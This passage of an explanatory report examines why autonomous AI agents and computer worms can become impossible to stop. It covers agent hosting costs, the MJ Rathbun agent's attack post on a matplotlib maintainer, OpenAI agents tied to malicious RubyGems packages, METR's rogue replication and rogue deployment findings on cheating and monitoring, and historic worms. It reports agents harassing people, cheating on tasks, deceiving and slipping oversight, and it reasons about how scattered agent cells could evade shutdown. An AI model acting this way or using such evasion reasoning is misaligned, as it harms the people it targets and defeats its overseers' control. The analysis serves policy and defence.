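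The second copy protects the agent against losing a host, but it uses up the reserve more than twice as fast. Dividing keys among machines involves the same trade-off. *Revised Proposal*, a plan for hosting autonomous agents on Akash, divides each agent's keys among three containers so that no single provider can read them. This costs $234 a month, or $7.80 a day, which is almost all of the income in the example.

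Near the break-even point, small changes in price greatly affect how long the agent can keep running. Halving the cost makes it last six times as long. Demand from other customers can shorten that time by pushing prices up. Overclock Labs reported that average daily revenue rose from $2,297 in February 2026 to $4,950 in May, partly because prices increased. A lease fixes the price only until it ends, so an agent that has to move at a busy time may no longer be able to cover its costs.

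Irregular income can bankrupt even an agent that makes a profit on average. Suppose an agent costs $20 a day to run and has a one-in-seven chance each day of landing a job that pays $150. It earns about $21.40 a day on average. With only $60 in reserve, it has a 63% chance of getting no job in the first three days and going broke.

### Automaton, an agent that has to pay or stop

In 2026, Conway Research, a small AI developer, built an open-source agent that is supposed to pay for its own computing, improve its own program and start copies of itself. *Automaton*, the project's own description of the program, presents it as the first AI to support itself "without needing a human". *Position*, a critical analysis by COAI Research, quotes the project's motto: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing."

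The agent depends on several companies, any of which could stop it without help from the others. It normally runs in Conway Research's own cloud, and Conway Research could shut down every copy there at once. Its model comes from another provider, which can refuse its requests. It keeps its money in USDC, which Circle can freeze, though the agent could then keep running until it used up whatever it had prepaid. It also needs a person to put in the first money, since a new wallet is empty.

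The claim that the agent needs no human is therefore true only in the sense that, once somebody has launched and funded it, nobody has to approve each purchase. The operator can't stop it simply by cancelling a credit card, as they could if they paid its bills, but there is still a single party that could stop it alone.

The program is open source and the agent can rewrite it, so either the operator or the agent could remove these dependencies by replacing Conway's cloud with machines on Akash, the outside model with an open-weight one, and USDC with ether. The agent would then be much harder to halt, but it would also have to rent a GPU for around $20 a day, absorb swings in the price of ether and probably pay for spare copies, all out of the same earnings.

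COAI Research discusses Automaton as an example of gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence over the economy little by little as AI systems take over their roles. The risk of this from agents like Automaton depends partly on whether they can earn enough to cover their running costs.

### Whether such agents earn enough

Public evidence on agents' earnings is thin, and most of it is discouraging. *I Helped Build an AI That Can Die*, an essay written in the voice of Anthropic's Claude, describes an agent that tries to keep its balance above $5, raise revenue and cut costs. At the rate it was spending, it had 15.9 days left. This is only one anecdote, but the countdown means that the agent was spending more than it earned.

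More people are paying to run agents. In March 2026, Akash Agents, a platform built by a member of Akash's community, began to offer one-click hosting for two popular agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and Messari found that the number of new leases per day then grew faster. But these are mostly assistants whose owners pay for them, so the growth is weak evidence about whether an agent can support itself. The sums are also small. Akash's tenants spent a total of $253,250 on leases in the first quarter, or less than $6 for each new lease.

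An agent that sells ordinary services such as writing or coding also faces competition from anybody who downloads the same program and buys answers from the same model, which should push prices down towards the cost of running the program. Large firms can undercut the agent too, just as David Bailey expected them to undercut self-owning taxis, and they don't have to keep spare copies in case a host throws them out.

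Agents have gained more from windfalls than from steady work. The one Spore.fun agent that survived got its roughly $114,000 from trading in its token, not from selling a service. At $20 a day, that sum would last more than 15 years, provided the agent could sell its holdings at that value. The $50,000 in bitcoin that Truth Terminal received would last almost seven years at the same rate.

The average agent's earnings are a poor guide to how long the luckiest ones will last. If someone launches a thousand agents and 999 go broke within weeks, the remaining one may have enough money to run for years without earning any more. That money could come from speculation, a gift or fraud. Waiting for such an agent to run out of money would not work, so its opponents would have to freeze its funds or cut off its hosts.

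## Anonymous hosting and operators who cannot be found

People can freeze an agent's money or cut off its hosts only if they know where the money and the hosts are. Asking the operator to switch the agent off is usually quicker, but the operator may be anonymous. An agent with an anonymous operator can look unstoppable to the people it harms, even though the operator could shut it down in seconds.

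### Hidden control and absent control

A hidden operator can still halt their agent, though outsiders don't know whom to ask. Nobody can halt an unrecallable agent, even if everyone knows who launched it. For example, prosecutors knew that Roman Storm had helped to develop Tornado Cash, but he could not shut down its pools.

If a hidden operator can still shut an agent down, finding that operator may be enough to stop it, because a court can order the shutdown or a victim can ask for it. A court can also punish someone who launched an agent that nobody can recall, but the agent will keep running.

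Outsiders can't tell whether an operator can still stop an agent by watching it, since either way it keeps running and nobody answers complaints. An operator who claims to have lost control may just be avoiding blame. A smart contract with no admin is better evidence of lost control, and so is an attestation from a sealed machine in a guarded data centre. An agent with neither probably has an operator who can stop it.

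*Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, a workshop summary from the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that websites check and record their users on the assumption that an identifiable human is behind each action. This makes it difficult to trace the operator of an agent, which may work through several tools and organisations that each see only part of what it does.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

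In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing graphs that has about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, rejected the change because the project accepts new code only if a human who understands it takes part. The agent then searched his past work and the internet for material about him, and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity.

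MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, warned that "no central actor" could shut such agents down. This is true of OpenClaw agents as a group, because hundreds of thousands of computers already had the software and some of the agents used open-weight models, but the person who installed a particular agent can normally switch it off.

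For several days nobody claimed MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh asked OpenClaw users to check whether the agent was theirs, since people often left these agents unattended and the operator might not have known what this one had done. He also studied its activity on GitHub, the code-sharing website where the agent had submitted its change. MJ Rathbun had worked day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. This was good evidence that a program was doing the posting, but it didn't show who ran it.

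About six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh, they said they had set up the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine and had its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did. They denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. When the agent reported that people were complaining, the operator told it to "act more professional".

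According to Metodo Viral's *Autonomous agents and online harassment in the AI era*, the post was probably genuine because whoever wrote it had access to the agent's GitHub account. But it contained nothing that would identify the author, who did not reply to MIT Technology Review. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had only pretended to be an agent. How much blame the operator deserves depends on which of these happened, but in all three cases a person could have stopped the attack.

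The operator could have shut down the virtual machine, changed the passwords or stopped paying for the models. But a comment from the agent's own account claimed that while a boss can dismiss an employee, an operator can do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a line to its instructions.

GitHub could also have acted, and it had more power than any other outside company because it hosted the agent's code, its comments and the website that carried the attack. GitHub's current terms, in effect since April 27, 2026, require a human to set up each account and answer for whatever an automated one does. But a free account requires only a valid email address, not a real name, so GitHub can hold somebody responsible in principle without knowing who it is. It can still close the account. ConductAtlas' *GitHub Terms of Service* (2026) quotes a clause that allows GitHub to do so "with or without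 cause, with or without notice".

Closing the account would have ended the agent's work on GitHub without anyone having to find the operator. But the program would have kept running on its virtual machine, and the operator could have connected it to another website. The model providers were less able to stop the agent. Each could refuse the agent's requests only if it worked out which customer was sending them, and the operator could then have switched to another provider.

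Shambaugh asked GitHub to leave the account in place as a public record and asked the operator to shut the agent down. The account then went quiet after publishing a post titled "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out". Shambaugh doesn't say whether the operator shut down the program or only stopped it from using GitHub. The operator could have stopped it at any time but let it run for six days after the attack. Shambaugh suspects the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it.

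### A large company as the unknown operator

An agent's operator can be hidden from its victims even when the operator isn't an anonymous individual. On May 5, 2026, suspicious packages began to appear on RubyGems, a public library of software for the programming language Ruby. Within a week there were more than 2,000, and the maintainers suspended new sign-ups for four days. The security company Socket reported the campaign on May 13 but didn't connect it with AI. Nobody publicly traced it to agents belonging to OpenAI until September 11, when three independent researchers did so, according to Johnson (2026) in *Researchers say OpenAI agents were behind May hacking campaign targeting RubyGems*.

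The agents had left plenty of clues. Some packages had "oai" in their filenames, and 15 listed it as the author. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems during what it called routine training, but said the tasks were benign and that it had been unable to verify the claims about malicious packages. The researchers could see only what the agents had uploaded, so they couldn't tell why the agents did it or how often they succeeded.

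OpenAI could have stopped these agents, but the site's maintainers didn't know to ask it. They could protect the site only by shutting out every new user, including legitimate ones. In such cases, victims depend on the operator to notice what its agents are doing and tell them.

An operator may also know what its agents are doing and not disclose it. The RubyGems packages shared some text with posts that OpenAI's agents had left on an old German wiki, which they used as a message board. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki many months before the public did.

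### Hosting companies that ignore complaints

People who can't find an agent's operator may be able to find the company hosting the agent. Most hosting companies will act on a well-founded complaint, but *bulletproof hosting* companies attract criminals by promising not to. The National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* explains that these companies obscure their customers' identities and often ignore police requests.

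A hosting company could switch off an agent running on its servers, and presumably would if the agent stopped paying. Outsiders who want the agent stopped have to put pressure on the company or its suppliers, which takes time.

On July 1, 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian hosting company, along with two affiliated companies and four people. The sanctions froze their assets in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with them. The security company Silent Push then detected Aeza's infrastructure moving to a different network. Aeza also set up a British company called Hypercore, according to Cyberwarzone's *Sanctions Hit Russia’s Bulletproof Hosting Provider*. The authorities did not sanction Hypercore until November.

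The sanctions cut Aeza off from American business but didn't shut down its servers. When a hosting company changes networks, its customers can stay, and their programs may be offline only briefly or not at all. An agent hosted by Aeza could probably have kept running through the summer.

SecurityWeek's *US and Allies Sanction Russian Bulletproof Hosting Service Providers* reports that the United States, Britain and Australia acted against two hosting businesses that day, Hypercore and Media Land. The three governments accused Media Land, based in St Petersburg, of serving the ransomware gangs LockBit, BlackSuit and Play. Having seen Aeza reappear under another name, they also sanctioned two of Media Land's sister companies, Data Center Kirishi and ML Cloud, and several individuals. According to The Record, one of the individuals was an employee who allegedly collected payments from customers.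 The Hacker News (2025) notes that the Treasury had sanctioned a fourth Russian host, Zservers, nearly five months before Aeza.

A single uncooperative host can undo much of the work of people trying to stop an agent. If 39 of the agent's 40 hosts agree within a day to refuse it but the last one ignores every request, the agent can keep running there for the months it may take to remove that host.

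The agent would still be vulnerable. Its host needs electricity and an internet connection, and the companies that provide these may be easier to persuade than the host. If the host is sanctioned, stablecoin issuers may freeze its wallets, which would make it harder for the agent to pay its rent. And unless the agent's keys are in a trusted execution environment (TEE), it has to trust that a company that works for criminals won't steal them.

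### Identity checks for cloud customers

In response to the attack, Shambaugh called for rules that would identify AI agents, trace them to their owners and make operators liable for what their agents do. The US government had already proposed something similar for cloud companies. On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule on "infrastructure as a service", the business of renting out computers over the internet. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the draft was based partly on a 2021 executive order about foreign hackers and partly on President Biden's order on AI.

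The law firm Blank Rome divides the proposal into three parts:

- American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to verify who their customers are, much as banks do.
- The Commerce Department could restrict or prohibit access by particular foreigners, or by people in particular places.
- Companies would have to report foreigners whom they knew to be training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

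Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the draft would cover proxy services, which relay internet traffic, and services that look up domain names, as well as rented servers. An agent might use several of these, so investigators would have more places to look for its operator's name.

The government took comments on the rule until the end of April 2024 but had not brought it into force a year later. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's 2026 guide, *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, still describes the final rule as forthcoming and says companies will have a year to comply once the government publishes it. The guide also reports that the bureau has meanwhile made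 customer checks a condition of some export licences for advanced AI chips.

If the rule took effect, it would help most with foreign operators who rent from American companies. It would also make it harder for an agent to rent a server by itself, because a program has no identity documents. But the rule wouldn't bind a host like Aeza or cover agents that people run on home computers, as many OpenClaw users do.

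Identity checks can't restore control that an operator has given up, but they could deter people from launching agents that nobody can recall, because operators would be easier to punish.

### METR's analysis of rogue replication

In 2024 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, considered a harder case, in which there is no operator to find. In what its researchers call rogue replication, agents outside human control copy themselves, earn money and use it to obtain more computers. According to PulseAugur's summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, such agents could make substantial sums from existing kinds of fraud and get GPUs through illegitimate channels. The researchers thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down all the hidden groups of machines.

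If AI agents divide themselves into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own machines and precautions, investigators who find one cell may learn nothing about the rest. Governments have spent heavily on eliminating insurgent groups and hacker networks that work this way, and have seldom caught everyone. The agents wouldn't need superhuman abilities, but they would have to do several difficult things well.

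The number of cells matters a great deal. Suppose the authorities have a 95% chance of finding each cell within a year, independently of the others.

| Number of cells | Chance of finding them all | Average number left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5 |

Even if the chance of finding each cell rose to 99%, the authorities would have only a 37% chance of finding all 100. Any cell they missed could then make new ones.

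These figures are invented, and they depend heavily on the assumption that each cell is found or missed independently. If every cell runs a copy of the same model, the cells will tend to make the same mistakes, and a method that exposes one may expose most of the others. If investigators had a 30% chance of discovering a weakness common to all 100 cells, their chance of finding every cell would be at least 30%, not 0.6%. The agents would have to vary their precautions deliberately, which is probably the most demanding part of the scenario.

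The agents must also have their own copies of a model, either an open-weight one or a stolen closed one, so that no provider can refuse their requests.

Cells would also have trouble getting money and hardware. Fraud victims complain to the police and to stablecoin issuers, so a cell that earns more from fraud is also easier to find. Powerful GPUs are scarce, and governments could watch more closely who buys new ones. Cells limited to old chips would fall further behind the AI systems available to everyone else. They might survive for years without growing. Even if the authorities couldn't eliminate them, the cells might not be able to take over a country or do large-scale damage.

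Each cell would run on hardware whose owner could unplug it if they knew what it was doing. Like MJ Rathbun's operator, the cells would be protected by other people's ignorance. An anonymous operator can change their mind and shut the agent down, but nobody would have that power over all the cells, so investigators would have to find every one. If they couldn't do so within the time limit, the agents would be unrecallable, even though no single machine was hard to switch off.

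METR did not go on to prioritize rogue replication. It put less emphasis on a specific test threshold for this threat and focused on more general abilities, such as adapting and working without help. Those abilities have since improved considerably. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of a later METR study, agents in early 2026 could handle tasks that would take a person more than two days. They have also shown some skill at deception. Moody describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people.

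The later study, published in May 2026, covers *rogue deployments* inside AI companies, in which agents run on a company's own computers without its permission. METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and examined 44 incidents in which AI systems had misbehaved. METR concluded that the agents of February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments.

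80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that developers train agents to be aggressive about solving the problems they are given, or at least about appearing to solve them. An agent might therefore take extra computing power just to finish a task. In METR's tests, 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

A rogue deployment inside a company is easier to halt than a hundred scattered cells because the company owns the machines, but it still has to notice what is running on them. Monitoring systems caught more than 80% of the attempts in METR's artificial scenarios. A company that misses an attempt can still shut the agents down when it finds them later, as long as no copy has reached a computer it doesn't own.

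## Computer worms that their authors could not stop

A company can usually shut down agents on its own machines once it notices them. It has much less power over copies that have reached other people's computers, where *worms* (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without human help) normally run. People have been trying to remove unwanted worms for more than forty years, and those who succeeded were often not the worms' authors.

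### Two worms that got away from their authors

Around 1980, John Shoch and Jon Hupp of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center built worms to make use of more than 100 office computers that were idle at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes a worm as a set of segments, each on its own machine, that keep sending one another status reports. If one segment stopped reporting, the others searched for an idle computer and sent it a request to restart with a copy of the worm. Computers in use did not accept these requests, and the worms contained no code for writing to a disk, so colleagues could lend their machines without much risk.

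One night the two researchers left a small worm running on a few machines, and by morning dozens of computers had crashed. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted, so that the worm could still take over a new machine but crashed it at once. Because none of the new copies worked, the worm kept spreading to more machines, and computers that were restarted crashed again. Nobody could tell which machines in the large building were still running the worm, and some were behind locked doors.

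Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this, so they had written every worm to stop when it received a particular message. When they sent that message over the network, all the worms stopped, leaving 100 crashed computers around the building. The researchers also wrote a "worm watcher", a program that could shrink or shut down any worm that grew beyond a set size. After the test period, their worms ran until somebody deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

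The stop message worked because it could reach every copy and because the corruption had not damaged the code that responded to it. It might have failed if a cable had broken. Shoch and Hupp explain that if the network splits in two, each half of a worm replaces the segments it can no longer contact, so one worm becomes two. A stop message sent during the split would reach only one of them, and the other could spread back when the connection returned.

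Robert Morris, who released a worm onto the internet on November 2, 1988, had no message he could send to stop it. The worm broke into computers through flaws in some versions of the Unix operating system. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* reports that it spread to thousands of machines and disrupted the network for many days.

The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. If a yes had always kept it out, administrators could have protected their machines by having them answer yes falsely. But Morris had the worm copy itself anyway after every seventh yes, according to court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*. This rule made the worm spread faster than he expected.

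Although Morris knew more about the worm than anyone else, he could only give advice. He asked a friend to post an anonymous apology with instructions for removing it. *A Tour of the Worm* gives the time of the message as 12:34 a.m. on November 3, about an hour after a programmer at Berkeley had posted a warning. The friend's message was the first to explain how one of the worm's attacks worked and how to defeat another, but it got stuck at a gateway that administrators had shut down to fight the worm. According to *The Morris Worm*, few people received the message in time, some institutions wiped their systems, and others stayed off the network for as long as a week.

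### The domain name that stopped WannaCry

WannaCry was a worm that encrypted people's files and demanded $300 in bitcoin to restore them. It began to spread on the morning of May 12, 2017, and reached more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries, including many in Britain's National Health Service, according to Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock*. It used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, but many people had not installed the fix.

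A British security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped the outbreak that afternoon without knowing it. In MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), he recounts that he ran a copy of the worm on a test machine and saw it try to contact an unregistered web domain, so he registered it. He routinely bought such domains, several thousand in the previous year, because malicious programs often use them to receive instructions, and whoever owns the domain can count the infected computers and may be able to take control of them.

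WannaCry quit if the domain answered, rather than using it to receive instructions. Hutchins briefly feared that registering the domain had triggered the encryption, because a colleague who had looked at the code told him so. He checked by running the program twice on a test machine. It did nothing when it could reach the domain, but encrypted his test files when he blocked the connection.

Hutchins doubts that the domain that WannaCry checked was intended as a kill switch. Researchers often study malware in a sealed test environment that answers every web request, even one to a domain that doesn't exist, so WannaCry may have been designed to quit when it got an answer, before anyone could examine it. Until Hutchins registered the domain, anyone who had read the code could have stopped the worm by paying to register it.

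But the domain stopped only copies that checked it, and MalwareTech warned that someone could release a version that didn't. Peter Mackenzie, a researcher at the security company Sophos, later found that this had happened on a large scale. In the last three months of 2018, Sophos blocked more than 5.1 million attempts to infect its customers' computers. Only 40 of them involved the original file. The rest came from more than 12,000 altered versions, and the check no longer worked in any of the 2,725 that Mackenzie could obtain. Whoever made the changes had edited the finished program instead of its source code, which suggests that they were not the original authors.

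The part that encrypts files was also broken in every version Mackenzie examined. These copies did little except spread, so victims saw no ransom note and had little reason to look for an infection. Sophos still blocked 4.3 million infection attempts in August 2019. Because Sophos's customer base changes, the figures can't show whether the worm was growing, but it was clearly not dying out quickly.

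The original worm also persisted. Jamie Hankins, who registered the domain with Hutchins, said it had prevented about 60 million activations in June 2019 alone. Those copies could have begun encrypting files if the domain had lapsed, so somebody has to maintain it to keep the outbreak halted. The altered versions show the risk of relying on a stop command or an expiry date in an agent that copies itself. If even a few copies lose the feature, they can keep spreading after the others have stopped.

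### Conficker, cut off from its author

Conficker first appeared on November 21, 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw the worm used. The most detailed account of the attempt to stop it is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 of the people involved.

Earlier worms that took remote instructions got them from a few dozen fixed domains, which security companies had learned to block. The Conficker worm calculated a new list of 250 domain names every day, and its author, who remains unidentified, needed to register only one to reach the infected computers. But researchers worked out the formula and could calculate the lists too. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage domain names set up the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked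 the names before the author could use them.

The author responded with a version that chose from 50,000 domain names a day, under the national domains of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to win those countries' cooperation and largely succeeded. However, copies of this version could also pass updates directly to one another without using a domain. In April 2009 a further version installed fake antivirus software designed to frighten people into paying for it. This version was programmed to remove itself on May 3, leaving the previous one in place.

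Shutting out the author did not stop the worm. A year after the first release, between 5 and 13 million computers still had one of the two early versions. The later version, however, fell from over a million internet addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. In 2011, SecurityWeek reported that the worm was still trying to make contact from at least four million addresses.

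The group could not order the copies to delete themselves, because the author had used encryption to block commands from anyone else who registered a domain. Some researchers thought that a skilled team could still have taken over the network with considerable effort. Owners therefore had to clean each infected computer themselves, and they often didn't know it was infected. One security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009, and many people with pirated copies of Windows had trouble getting it or were reluctant to try. Conficker also spread on USB drives, so an employee's drive could reinfect a company's network after the company had cleaned it.

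Blocking the domains may also have shut out the one person who could have halted most of the copies with a command. It was still sensible, because the author showed no wish to halt the worm and might have used millions of computers for a serious attack. Members of the group told The Rendon Group that preventing this was their greatest success and failing to clean the infected machines their greatest failure. They may be taking too much credit for the success, since the author, according to the study, didn't seem to be trying very hard.

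Defenders also had to keep registering domains indefinitely to keep the author out. In late 2008 the security company FireEye had tried the same method against Srizbi, a network of infected computers that sent spam. For about two weeks it registered the domains before the criminals could, but it couldn't afford to continue, and they regained control.

Conficker meets the definition of unrecallable better than any of the AI agents described so far. Microsoft, the managers of the domain name system and others worked together across more than 100 countries to stop the worm, but more than a year later they had neither halted nor retrieved it. It would have disappeared if every owner had cleaned and patched their computer, but nobody could organise that.

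### PlugX, abandoned by its operators

PlugX lets its operators control a computer remotely. The Justice Department says the Chinese government paid a hacking group known as Mustang Panda to develop a version of it. One variant linked to the group, apparently built in 2020, copies itself onto any USB drive plugged into an infected computer. Its copies contacted a fixed internet address for instructions, but by 2023 the operators no longer controlled that address.

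In September 2023, researchers at the French security company Sekoia acquired the address for $7. Aimé and Meslay (2024) report in *Unplugging PlugX* that it was soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second. Over the next six months, they recorded requests from 2.5 million different addresses in more than 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 addresses on a typical day. The number of infected computers could be higher or lower, because one computer can use several addresses over time and many computers in an office may share one. The requests show that the worm was still active in much of the world, although its operators could not command it through the address Sekoia had acquired.

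SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* quotes Sekoia's warning that anyone who took over the server could send their own commands to the infected machines. Conficker's encryption had prevented this, but PlugX's was weak. A criminal could have used this weakness to take over tens of thousands of computers for $7, but it also let the researchers command the worm to delete itself.

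Aimé and Meslay could easily remove PlugX from a computer, but the computer could catch it again from an infected USB drive. They worked out a way to clean the drives too, but it worked only on drives that were plugged in at the time, and it meant moving and deleting files on a stranger's drive. They concluded that the way PlugX spreads makes it "nearly unstoppable".

Sekoia also didn't want to alter other people's computers on its own authority, so it offered to let each country's police or national cybersecurity team decide. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks, 22 showed interest in removing the worm, and ten went ahead, under the supervision of Paris prosecutors and the French gendarmerie. The campaign sent 59,475 removal programs to 5,539 addresses, almost 11 per address,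 perhaps because many computers shared an address or cleaned machines became infected again.

In the United States, the FBI tested the commands to make sure they did not interfere with anything else on the computers. It then obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024. By the time the last one expired on January 3, 2025, the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. Even if none of these were among the 5,539 addresses, the two figures total less than 10,000, about a tenth of the number of addresses that had contacted Sekoia each day.

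Because Sekoia controlled the address, it could technically clean infected computers in any country, but in most countries nobody authorised the cleanup. Some agents likewise keep running because those who could stop them are unwilling to. This happened with PlugX even though hardly anyone had a reason to want the worm to survive.

### Worms in a software registry

JavaScript programmers download ready-made packages from npm, a registry that GitHub owns. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm. The worm stole developers' passwords and access keys, published them on GitHub, and used them to add itself to other packages. Krebs on Security counted at least 187 infected packages on September 16, and SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* later put the total at 195, with more than 500 malicious versions.

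The worm spread through a registry owned by GitHub alone, so GitHub could cut off its main route by deleting the infected versions and locking the stolen accounts. Nobody had that kind of power over Conficker. But deleting a package from the registry doesn't remove it from computers that have already downloaded it or make a published password secret again, so the developers had to replace their own passwords. GitHub has since planned to make some publishing keys expire after seven days to limit the damage from future thefts.

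GitHub also has to find the infected packages first. People publish more than 30,000 packages on npm each day, and hundreds of them contain malicious code. GitHub scans them all automatically, but a person checks each suspicious one before the company acts, and a worm can spread in the meantime. GitHub keeps the manual check because wrongly blocking even 1% of packages would disrupt hundreds of legitimate publishers every day.

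CanisterWorm, which appeared on March 20, 2026, could move between systems within seconds, according to ThaiCERT's *New “CanisterWorm” Malware Targets Kubernetes via npm, Deploys Kamikaze Wiper* (2026). It infected more than 45 npm packages and wiped data on computers set to Iran's time zone or to Farsi. Some botnets, networks of infected computers under common command, now keep their instructions on a blockchain so that defenders can't cut them off by seizing a server or a domain. CanisterWorm used a canister on the Internet Computer blockchain for this, which ThaiCERT says made the worm harder to deal with. However, the network's token holders could have voted to remove the canister, and the worm still depended on GitHub's registry for one of its main ways of spreading.

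### When a population of copies dies out

A worm's survival depends on how fast it spreads compared with how fast people remove it. Suppose each copy makes an average of b new copies per week, and people remove each copy at an average rate of d per week. If b is no greater than d, the worm eventually dies out. If b is greater, the worm may still die out by chance while it has only a few copies.

Let q be the probability that one copy and all its descendants die out. The next thing that happens to the copy is either its removal, with probability d/(b + d), or the creation of a second copy, with probability b/(b + d). If there is a second copy, the descendants of both have to die out, which has probability q². Therefore:

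q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. When b is greater than d, the correct one is d/b. A worm that starts with n copies dies out only if the descendants of all n die out, which has probability (d/b)^n.

| Rate of copying (removal rate d = 1) | Starting with 1 copy | 10 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1.01 | 99% | 91% | 61% |
| b = 1.1 | 91% | 39% | 0.9% |
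| b = 2 | 50% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

With b = 1.1, a single copy has a 91% chance of dying out, while fifty copies have less than a 1% chance of all dying out. People therefore have the best chance of eliminating a slow-spreading worm while it is on only a few machines. They rarely notice it that early. WannaCry had infected far more than fifty computers by the time Hutchins got back from lunch.

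A worm that is certain to die out may still take a long time to do so. Suppose it has 100,000 copies, with b = 0.9 and d = 1, so that people remove copies slightly faster than new ones appear. The chance that the worm had died out would reach 50% after about 96 weeks. If the two rates were exactly equal, this would take more than 2,700 years. An agent counts as unrecallable only within a stated time, so a population like this could be unrecallable for a year, or for many lifetimes, even though it is mathematically certain to disappear.

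The formula also assumes that a worm never runs out of computers to infect, which is wrong for a large outbreak. If only K computers are vulnerable and n of them already have the worm, each copy finds new ones at a rate closer to b(1 − n/K). The number of copies then levels off at K(1 − d/b), which is about 9% of the vulnerable computers when b = 1.1 and d = 1. Conficker levelled off similarly at several million. In this model, a computer that is cleaned without fixing the flaw can be infected again, whereas installing the fix permanently reduces K.

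The assumption that people remove each copy independently is a more serious problem. Hutchins stopped every unaltered copy of WannaCry that could reach the domain, however many there were. If there is a 2% chance each week that somebody finds a kill switch like that domain, the worm has about a 65% chance of being stopped within a year, whether it has fifty copies or fifty million. The same is true of the hidden cells of AI agents that METR considered, if they all have the same weakness.

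The rates b and d also change as people react. Conficker's author raised b by adding new ways to spread. Victims raise d when a worm does obvious damage, and the broken versions of WannaCry probably lasted so well partly because they did none. The formula also leaves out dormant copies, such as PlugX on a USB drive that nobody has touched for a year.

### How AI agents differ from worms

An AI agent that carries its own model is much larger than a worm, so it takes longer to copy. A 3-megabyte worm takes less than three seconds to copy over a 10-megabit-per-second connection. The 7-gigabyte model from the Ethereum example would take more than an hour and a half, and the most capable open-weight models are many times larger. Most of the home and office computers that Conficker infected would also be too weak to run such a model at a useful speed.

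Running the model would also make the agent easier to notice. The Rendon Group explains that Conficker limited its use of processing power and bandwidth to avoid slowing its victims' computers and being noticed. A language model under heavy load uses most of a graphics processor. In the formula, the model's size would lower b and its use of computing power would raise d.

An agent can avoid both problems by leaving the model elsewhere and copying only the small program that sends it requests. But then a commercial model provider could stop all the copies at once, much as registering a single domain stopped WannaCry.

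Worms also have the advantage of not paying for the computers they use. PlugX kept spreading with no income and no active operator at its old address, whereas an agent that rents its machines has to keep earning money. But because the agent pays its hosts, they have less reason to remove it than the owner of an infected computer has to delete a worm.

An agent that rents computers also doesn't need a flaw in anybody's software. Conficker, WannaCry and the Morris worm relied on particular flaws, and people could protect a computer by fixing them, but no software update will stop an agent from renting a server from a company that accepts cryptocurrency. An agent could also break into computers as worms do, and fixing one flaw might only slow it down, because it could look for another. The OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 show that agents can already carry out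 serious intrusions. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, but that won't help owners who leave their computers without updates for two years, as Mackenzie found some had.

The biggest difference from these worms may be that an agent can change its own methods. The original WannaCry kept checking a domain that had been stopping it for years, and PlugX kept contacting an address its operators no longer controlled. Conficker adapted quickly, but only because its author rewrote it. A capable agent could do some of that work itself, for example by noticing that a domain no longer answered correctly and arranging another way for its copies to communicate. It could then keep adapting after police arrested its operator.

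Adaptability creates risks for the agent. A program that rewrites itself can make a mistake and copy it everywhere, much as one corrupted copy seems to have wrecked Xerox's small worm overnight. Opponents can also manipulate an agent through the messages it reads from strangers, which they could not do with Conficker. People made Spore.fun's agents repeat insults and talked Freysa into giving away its prize money.

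The agents on public record have also existed in very small numbers. The Spore.fun family, for example, had only 14 members. Bad luck alone is often enough to wipe out a population that small. Conficker had millions of copies, most of them on the computers of people who had never heard of it.

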